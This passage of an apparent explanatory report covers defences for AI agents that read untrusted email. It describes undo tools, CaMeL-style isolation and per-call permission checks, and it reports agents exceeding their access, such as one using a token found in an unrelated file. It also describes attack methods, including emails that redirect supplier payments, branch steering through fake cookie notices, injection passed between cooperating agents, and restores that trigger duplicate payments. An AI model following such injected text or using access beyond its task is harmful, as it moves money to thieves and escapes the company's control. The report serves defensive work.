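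CoAgent has no reverse script for sending external mail or making a payment. It marks these tools as unrecoverable and holds their calls until all higher-priority agents have finished. This prevents an agent from sending a quote based on a price that a colleague's agent is about to change. CoAgent doesn't check whether the message or payment is right, so it would briefly delay a payment prompted by a malicious email but wouldn't stop it.

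The saved data also disappears when the agent's session ends, because the software then has no more conflicts to resolve. A clerk who discovers a bad edit the next morning would need another copy. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose *NaSh*, a design for a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language and keeps the old version of every changed file for as long as disk space allows. They reason that someone who leaves the details to a model may notice a mistake only after doing a lot of other work. With the old versions, the user could reverse one operation without reversing everything after it. Since the design can't undo calls to outside services, it blocks them unless the user gives permission.

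### POLAR's search for an inverse

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a change can be undone before the agent makes it, instead of building an undo for each tool. A person first writes down how the tools relate to each other, for example that one tool exactly reverses another, or partly reverses it for a fee. When the agent proposes a change, the software searches these relations for a sequence of steps that would undo it.

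Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the confidence its author assigned to the relation. A step that compensates with some loss scores w(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the loss. With w = 0.95 and ℓ = 0.10, for instance, the score is 0.855. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software refuses the agent's call if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence.

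An outgoing message scores 0, so POLAR blocks it. A payment's score depends on how the relations are written. If they list a refund tool as compensating for payments at a small loss, a payment might pass, even one to a thief who will never send a refund. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that finding an inverse doesn't prove that recovery will work.

In tests with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, POLAR improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. A small model's score at the airline rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but a larger model's score at the shop fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times. Such requests can be ordinary, and a shop's agent that can't handle them is of little use.

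The search may have contributed little even to the gains. In one variant, POLAR accepted only exact inverses between two tools. The airline's tools included no such pairs, so POLAR blocked almost every change, yet the scores improved about as much as with the full version (by 0.087 and 0.080). Weak agents may do better when they change less. The study measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, so it can't show whether the search makes an agent safer.

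### What recovery is worth

The value of undo is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let D be the damage from a successful attack if the company recovers nothing, r the chance that recovery works, and c the cost of attempting it. The expected loss from each successful attack is then

(1 − r)D + c.

Suppose D is $50,000. Ten successful attacks cost $500,000 if the company can't undo the changes and doesn't try. If recovery works 95% of the time and costs $500 per attempt, each attack costs $2,500 in expected damage plus $500, so the ten cost $30,000. To save as much by resisting attacks instead, the company would have to cut successful attacks from ten to 0.6.

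Trying to recover is worthwhile whenever the chance of success multiplied by the damage it would undo is greater than the cost of trying. Here the chance only needs to exceed 1%, so a company should usually try even when recovery looks hopeless.

The actual cost could be far from the average. If the ten recoveries are independent, there is a 60% chance that all of them work and the company pays only $5,000, and a 40% chance that at least one fails and it pays at least $55,000. Attacks that exploit the same weakness may also defeat the same backup, which would make very low and very high costs both more likely.

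The 95% is the least certain number, because r depends on whether someone notices the attack before the undo window closes. Suppose recovery always works within a window of length w and never works afterwards. If the time until someone notices follows an exponential distribution, meaning that discovery is equally likely in every remaining hour, with an average of m, then

r = 1 − e^(−w/m).

| Undo window | Average time until someone notices | Chance of recovery | Cost of ten attacks |
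|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 16 hours | 0.05% | $505,000 |
| 48 hours | 16 hours | 95% | $30,000 |
| 48 hours | 4 days | 39% | $308,000 |
| 30 days | 4 days | 99.9% | $5,300 |

A 48-hour undo window is excellent for a company that notices a malicious change within a day, but poor for one that takes most of a week. A 30-second window, such as the longest Gmail offers for unsending an email, leaves a company slightly worse off than having no undo at all, because the company spends money on recovery attempts that nearly always come too late.

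Real discoveries don't follow such a regular curve. Few people check supplier records on a Sunday, and an attacker can choose to start then. The damage can also grow with time. If a thief's account number stays in the database, the furniture maker may send a second payment to it the following Friday.

The time available to undo a change can also be shorter than the period set in the software. Suppose the agent changes the timber supplier's account number on Monday morning. The database may keep the old number for years, but once Friday's payment run has sent the money, restoring the number won't bring back the money. The company has four days to catch the change, and the supplier probably won't ask about the missing payment until after that. Notifying the finance manager whenever a bank account changes could cut the time until discovery from weeks to hours, and it might help more than a longer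 version history.

### Harm before the repair

The formula assumes that a successful recovery removes all the damage, which is often too optimistic. The car rental companies that depended on PocketOS got their data back, but only after a chaotic weekend. If each attack on the furniture maker also causes $10,000 of disruption before the repair, ten attacks cost an extra $100,000, even if every recovery works.

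Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't measure severity by reversibility. A change to a supplier's bank details can be restorable for four days and still be the most dangerous edit the agent can make. A company that lets every R1 write through without asking also lets this one through, so bank details need their own rule, whatever their class.

### When undoing erases honest work

Undoing an agent's edit can also erase other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent had edited and another person had then changed. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later work every time. A second method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, which protected the later work but left the agent's edit in place. A third method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. This worked when the later change was in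 a different paragraph, but when both had changed the same line, the method left the file for a person to resolve.

Undoing an agent's action also removed later work in other software. In a small database where the agent had created a table, the obvious way to undo this was to delete the table, which also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so the recovery would have passed a check against that earlier state. In Git, a program that tracks versions of code, a standard undo command removed a colleague's later contribution from the current version and kept the agent's. The researchers chose these small tests to expose problems, so the results don't show how often recovery goes wrong.

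For a single field, a conditional update avoids much of this. The furniture maker can tell the database to restore the supplier's old account number only if the record still contains the thief's. Orders that arrived during the week stay untouched. If someone has already entered a third number, the update changes nothing, and a clerk can find out which number is right. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, such updates restored the old value when nobody had changed the field since, and otherwise kept the later value.

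Recovery is even harder when several agents make changes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes that these changes can be interleaved, so reversing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others. If one agent changed a price and another sent a quote based on it, restoring the price leaves a quote that no longer matches it.

### Undo as another way in

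Undoing an action also changes data, and an attacker may want to trigger it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can return to an earlier checkpoint after an error. Returning to a checkpoint resets the agent's memory of what it did but doesn't reverse a payment that a bank has already made, so the agent tries to pay again. Banks usually detect duplicates by a reference number, but the model writes a new request with a different number, so the second payment looks genuine. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten trials with a restore led to a duplicate payment, while the ten trials without one produced none.

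An outsider who can make the agent restore itself to an earlier state might get paid twice. A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues found that a manager's single-use approval worked a second time, for a different action, when the service that checked it kept no record of used approvals. When the service kept a record, it rejected every reuse.

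Records of payments and approvals should be kept somewhere that a restore can't reset. Zheng and colleagues propose software that logs each irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, the software compares every new request with the log. It returns the earlier result if the request means the same thing as a logged one, and blocks the request if a detail such as the recipient has changed. They hadn't yet built the software, and the comparison would rely on a language model that could make mistakes or be deceived.

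Few researchers have worked on recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27 included any way to roll back changes. They argue that a rollback needs the same authority checks as any other change.

The furniture maker could keep the undo tools away from its agent and let only the finance manager restore supplier records. A malicious email then couldn't make the agent restore a record or tamper with the old versions. But under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, an edit that the agent can't reverse without another person's help is R3 rather than R1, so the agent has to ask for approval every time. A company that followed the scheme strictly would have a safer undo, but its clerk would have more edits to approve.

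## Limiting what an agent may write after reading untrusted email

Undo tools help after a bad write, but a company can also prevent some bad writes by limiting what an agent can do once it has read untrusted email, so that fooling the model isn't enough to change a record or move money. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that can use tools but never receives untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

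### How CaMeL keeps the email out of the plan

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses this request to explain the design:

1. The planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
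2. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email.
3. The second model, which CaMeL calls the quarantined model, reads the email and returns Bob's address. The program accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the email counts as untrusted too.
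5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the message goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They are labels on data that a policy can use to allow or refuse a call, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which were tokens that granted permission to write to a file.

If the email also tells the assistant to delete the inbox, no mail is deleted, even if nobody recognises the attack, because the program has no step that deletes mail. But the email can still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's original proposal and added the tags and the policy check to address it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, states the aim as a requirement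 that changing data labelled untrusted not change any value the program treats as trusted.

Willison considered CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. He argued that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate because attackers will look for the other 1%. Debenedetti and colleagues were more cautious, writing that prompt injection was not fully solved. Someone has to write and update the policies, and users who have to approve too many actions may stop reading the requests.

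### What the protection costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, messaging and travel tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). The attacker's text arrives in tool results, such as an email the agent reads. The benchmark checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

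Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support that claim on security, but much less on completing ordinary tasks. In *AttriGuard* (2026), He, Zhu and colleagues ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and none of the attacks succeeded. However, the agent completed only 38% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 58% without a defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

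CaMeL compares better under attack, when the undefended Gemini agent completed about 43% of its users' tasks, almost the same share as with CaMeL, presumably because the attacks distracted it. CaMeL was also slow, averaging 165 seconds per task under one type of attack, compared with 11 seconds for the undefended agent.

The planning model fails at ordinary tasks partly because it has to write the whole program before any tool returns a result. An ordinary agent can read a search result and then identify the date in it. CaMeL's planner needs the format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of what every tool returns. They consider this a small, one-time job for a company. A test with poor descriptions would understate CaMeL's performance, which may partly explain why results vary.

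CaMeL also reduces task completion less when the model is better at planning. On a second benchmark, in which a main agent divides professional tasks among four specialised agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo without any defence. They warn against concluding that it is immune, since attackers who adapt to a model have succeeded against every leading model in a large test. But the result means AgentDojo's fixed attacks can no longer show whether the best models need CaMeL. The case for using CaMeL with these models rests on its guarantee that an email can't add a step to the agent's plan.

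### How attackers can still get through

That guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when agents pass work to each other. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, a main agent has the results summarised, and a third sends the message. All three run CaMeL. One database entry contains an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

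The first two agents treat the entry as untrusted data, and their plans don't change. But the main agent then includes the summary in its request to the third agent. The third agent's planner treats the whole request as if its user had written it, so it adds a step to email the outsider.

The same thing could happen at the furniture maker if one agent reads invoices and instructs another to update supplier records. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data between agents in separate fields. The interpreter blocks any call that puts data from a tool in the instruction field. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL, 0.5% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the fix.

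These tests used CaMeL without policies on where values may come from, so they measured only the effect of separating planning from reading. They are weak evidence of how well CaMeL resists attacks that need no extra step, such as replacing the account number in a change the user requested.

An attacker can also exploit choices that the plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to prepare for whatever might appear, so the average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. One common branch closes cookie notices. In an attack the researchers call branch steering, they put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and clicking on it took the agent to the attacker's website. An email could similarly exploit the branch "if the supplier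 has changed banks, update the record", because the attacker only has to make the condition appear true.

Another weakness is that CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time. If the last step of a job breaks a rule, earlier steps may already have changed something that the company now has to undo. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the complete plan before any tool runs. Its rules can restrict the order of events, such as requiring an approval before a certain action, and can forbid payments that use a recipient or amount taken from untrusted text. If a plan breaks a rule, the software shows the planner how, so that it can try again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans, and it can't apply rules that depend on actual values until the plan runs.

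### At most two of three powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which opens with the example of an email assistant, offers a rule that doesn't require rebuilding the agent. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of three powers: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally (quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions (Blockchain.News, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*).

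The furniture maker's accounts-payable agent has all three. To let it work unsupervised, the company would have to remove one:

- Without write access, it could read the mail and the supplier records and tell the finance manager what needs doing.
- Without access to company records, it could read an email and acknowledge it, but not say when the invoice will be paid.
- Without untrusted input, it could update records and send messages at the manager's request, but not open mail from suppliers.

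The rule is easy to apply and would have flagged Zenity's customer service agent before anyone attacked it, but following it does not guarantee safety. The diagram that Conffab describes labels any two powers "safe", yet an agent that can only read incoming mail and forward it to accounts payable could still have followed the instructions in the October invoice email. Meta is more careful in its text, promising only that the rule avoids the most severe consequences.

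Applying the rule only within a single session also leaves a gap. Suppose an agent saves a summary of a malicious email on Monday, and another session with access to the supplier records reads it on Tuesday. Unless the company treats the summary as untrusted, neither session counts as having all three powers. If the company instead allows all three and relies on supervision, it takes on the approval burden that wears reviewers down.

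### Checking permission for every call

An agent's permissions can also be much narrower than general write access. Companies often approve access to a whole mailbox or database before the agent starts, when nobody knows which calls it will make. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should instead decide whether to allow each tool call when the agent makes it. Software outside the model compares the operation, the record and the details with what the user delegated, and can refuse the call. This check can restrict who receives an email and what it contains, which a general permission to send email doesn't do.

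The agent's credentials can be just as narrow. The agent first proves which program it is, which gives it no right to change anything. It then receives a credential for a particular action only after the system has checked the request, instead of holding a permanent login. The furniture maker's agent might get a credential that lets it add one invoice to the timber supplier's account and that expires after a few minutes. The system should also revoke the credential when the task ends, because the manager might cancel the task before the credential expires.

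Surapani and colleagues illustrate these checks with a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send salary information to an outside address. The software blocks the salary lookup because the user delegated only reading the calendar. It blocks the email because the user didn't delegate that either, and because the instruction came from untrusted text. It then shows the user what it blocked, and the user can allow the action once if it was legitimate. This is a worked example, so it doesn't show how often such checks would interfere with real work.

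They also recommend that an agent lose its automatic right to write once it has read untrusted content. Each later write in the session would need new authorization, even if the agent still had the tool for it. An agent that reads mail all day would need authorization for almost every write, so software would have to grant most of the authorizations.

Checks on single calls can miss harm that builds up over many calls. None of the mechanisms in the review limits the total information an agent can collect through calls that are each permitted. Tenable's travel agent had the same problem on a small scale when it fetched three reservations with a tool meant to fetch one.

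### Testing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, the defence that He, Zhu and colleagues propose, lets the agent read the email and then tests whether the email caused its next action:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software holds it.
2. A second model rewrites the outside text to keep its facts but weaken its commands. For example, it turns a direct order to send a report into a neutral statement that the text calls for this.
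3. The agent runs again from the same point, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten text.
4. If the agent proposes the same call again, the software carries out the original. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. If the call has disappeared, the software blocks it.

AttriGuard relies on the idea that a user's request should still lead to the same action after the email's commanding tone is removed. None of the fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded against it, and it interfered with ordinary work much less than CaMeL. With the Llama 3.3 model, the agent completed 54% of ordinary tasks with AttriGuard, 37% with CaMeL and 60% without a defence.

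AttriGuard cannot guarantee protection, however, because the model that chooses the actions still reads the email. He, Zhu and colleagues tested it by giving an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases (7%) with Gemini and six (10%) with Llama. Three other defences failed in 30% to 82% of the cases with Gemini. In every successful attack on AttriGuard, the attacker got the agent to visit a website by merely mentioning that more information was available there, which made the visit look like a reasonable part of the user's task.

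The tests leave out cases in which the user explicitly lets outside text decide what the agent does, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". This exclusion matters for accounts payable, where a finance manager may have told the agent to update suppliers' details whenever they write in. A thief's email then doesn't need to be phrased as a command. The agent would probably propose the same edit after the rewriting, because the manager's instruction gives it a reason to.

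### One change of bank details, four designs

Suppose the furniture maker's agent receives the email from the fake timber supplier asking for a new account number, and the model believes it. The result depends on what the agent is able to do:

| What the agent has | The thief's request | An honest supplier's request |
|---|---|---|
| A broad token | The agent changes the account | The agent changes the account |
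| Permissions for each operation, excluding bank details | The database refuses the edit | A clerk has to make the edit |
| Origin tracking, with a policy on bank details | The interpreter blocks the new number | The edit waits for a number from a trusted source |
| The right to draft only | A clerk receives a proposed edit | A clerk has to check and release the edit |

With the broad token, only the model's judgement protects the money. This design blocks no honest work, which is presumably why companies choose it.

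If permissions are set for each operation, the database rejects the agent's edit to a supplier's account number no matter how convincing the email is. But the company has to close every other route to the same result. If the agent can type an account number directly into a payment, a thief can put a new number on an invoice without changing the supplier's record. The payment run should therefore take account numbers only from the supplier records. Blocking these edits inconveniences honest suppliers little because they rarely change banks. Barring the agent from changing delivery dates as well would inconvenience them much more, since they may change those every week.

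Origin tracking works differently depending on what the manager asked for. If the manager asked the agent to enter today's invoices, the plan contains no edit to bank details, and the email can't add one. But if the manager asked it to update the account number from the supplier's latest email, the plan does contain that edit, and CaMeL would enter the thief's number unless a policy stopped it.

Unlike a fixed permission, this approach still lets the agent make the edit when the account number comes from outside the email. A clerk could call the supplier at the phone number already on file and enter the account number in a form that the interpreter treats as trusted. The agent could then update the record and send the confirmation. But setting this up takes far more work than removing one permission, and the extra work is hard to justify for a field that changes a few times a year.

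An agent that can only draft handles the widest range of requests. It can prepare the edit, find the supplier's old number and write a reply. The draft must have no effect until the clerk releases it, so the payment run has to ignore it until then. This design moves the risk to the clerk, who may trust a tidy draft more than the email behind it. The draft should therefore show that the new number came from an unverified email, and the system could require the clerk to record the phone call before releasing it. Nothing gets released overnight, which matters more for customers waiting for answers than for a supplier whose next payment is on Friday.

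The company needs the phone call to tell the thief from the real supplier, because none of the four designs can do this. The last three designs give the company time to make the call before any money moves.

### When the email contains the task

One objection to these limits is that people want email agents to act on what emails say. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that designs like CaMeL struggle when the untrusted text itself specifies which actions are necessary. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolating the email also makes an agent ignore genuine approvals.

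Many office tasks need less freedom than this suggests. In Willison's 2023 example, a user asks the assistant to add the action items in Julia's email to a to-do list. CaMeL can do this because the user has chosen the action and the email supplies only the text of the items. CaMeL couldn't then carry out whatever the items say. Similarly, a customer ordering tables supplies the product, quantity and delivery date, but the company has already decided that an order leads to a quote.

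A company could therefore write the plan in advance. The furniture maker's plan might let an email lead to one of four results: entering an invoice, proposing a new delivery date, drafting a change of bank details, or passing the message to a clerk. Branch steering shows that an attacker can write an email that leads to any of these, so each has to be safe for a stranger to trigger. The company can check four results, but it could never check everything an agent with a broad token might try. The company also has to keep the email away from the planning model. This takes some care in products like Copilot Studio, where the message that starts the agent can contain both instructions from the agent's author and details of the email.

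A genuine approval can reach the agent outside email. If a department head approves a refund in the expenses system, the interpreter can trust that record while still treating an email that says the head approved it as untrusted. This works only for approvals that the company has a system for, and employees may find it slower than approving by email.

The objection is much stronger for an assistant that must handle whatever a client asks. Nobody can list the results in advance, and a fixed plan would pass most messages to a person. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. Its designs make agents more secure by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks, a trade-off stated openly in the paper. A company that wants an agent to do anything a client might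 ask has to rely on drafts and approvals, or accept that some attacks will work.

### Older systems with one kind of login

A company can give an agent separate permissions for each operation only if the system supports them. An old accounting program may have only one type of login, which can edit every field. Newer services can have the same problem. Railway customers, for example, could limit a token to one project but apparently not to one kind of action.

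The company can solve this by putting a gateway in front of the old system, a small program that holds the login and offers the agent only a few calls, such as "add invoice" and "propose new bank details". The gateway checks each call and carries out the permitted ones. Because the agent never receives the password, it can't make any other call to the old system, even if an email has completely taken over the model.

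This arrangement can fail in two ways. First, the PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, and an agent that finds the accounting password the same way can bypass the gateway. Second, some older programs save a whole record at once, so if the gateway passes on everything the agent sends, an update to a phone number can also contain a new account number. The gateway should instead fetch the current record, change only the permitted field and save the result.

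A gateway next to the database may also receive too little information about the request. Surapani and colleagues compare several places to put the check. A check built into the agent's software can use the user's task and the emails the agent has read, but it misses any call that takes another route. A check at the database catches every call, but may receive only a valid login and the requested edit. Without information on whether an account number came from an email or from a clerk, it has to allow both or refuse both. The researchers therefore recommend combining several checks and sending information about the task and its sources with the call.

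A small company can start with a simpler rule that blocks the agent from changing any bank details. The rule works without tracking where an account number came from, and it also protects against an agent that confuses two suppliers. OpenAI likewise advises enterprises that access controls must still work when an agent is mistaken.

The gateway can add an undo window to a program that lacks one. It can save the old value before each edit it permits, where the agent can't reach it. If payments also go through the gateway, it can hold any payment to a recently changed account for a few days, even if a clerk made the change.
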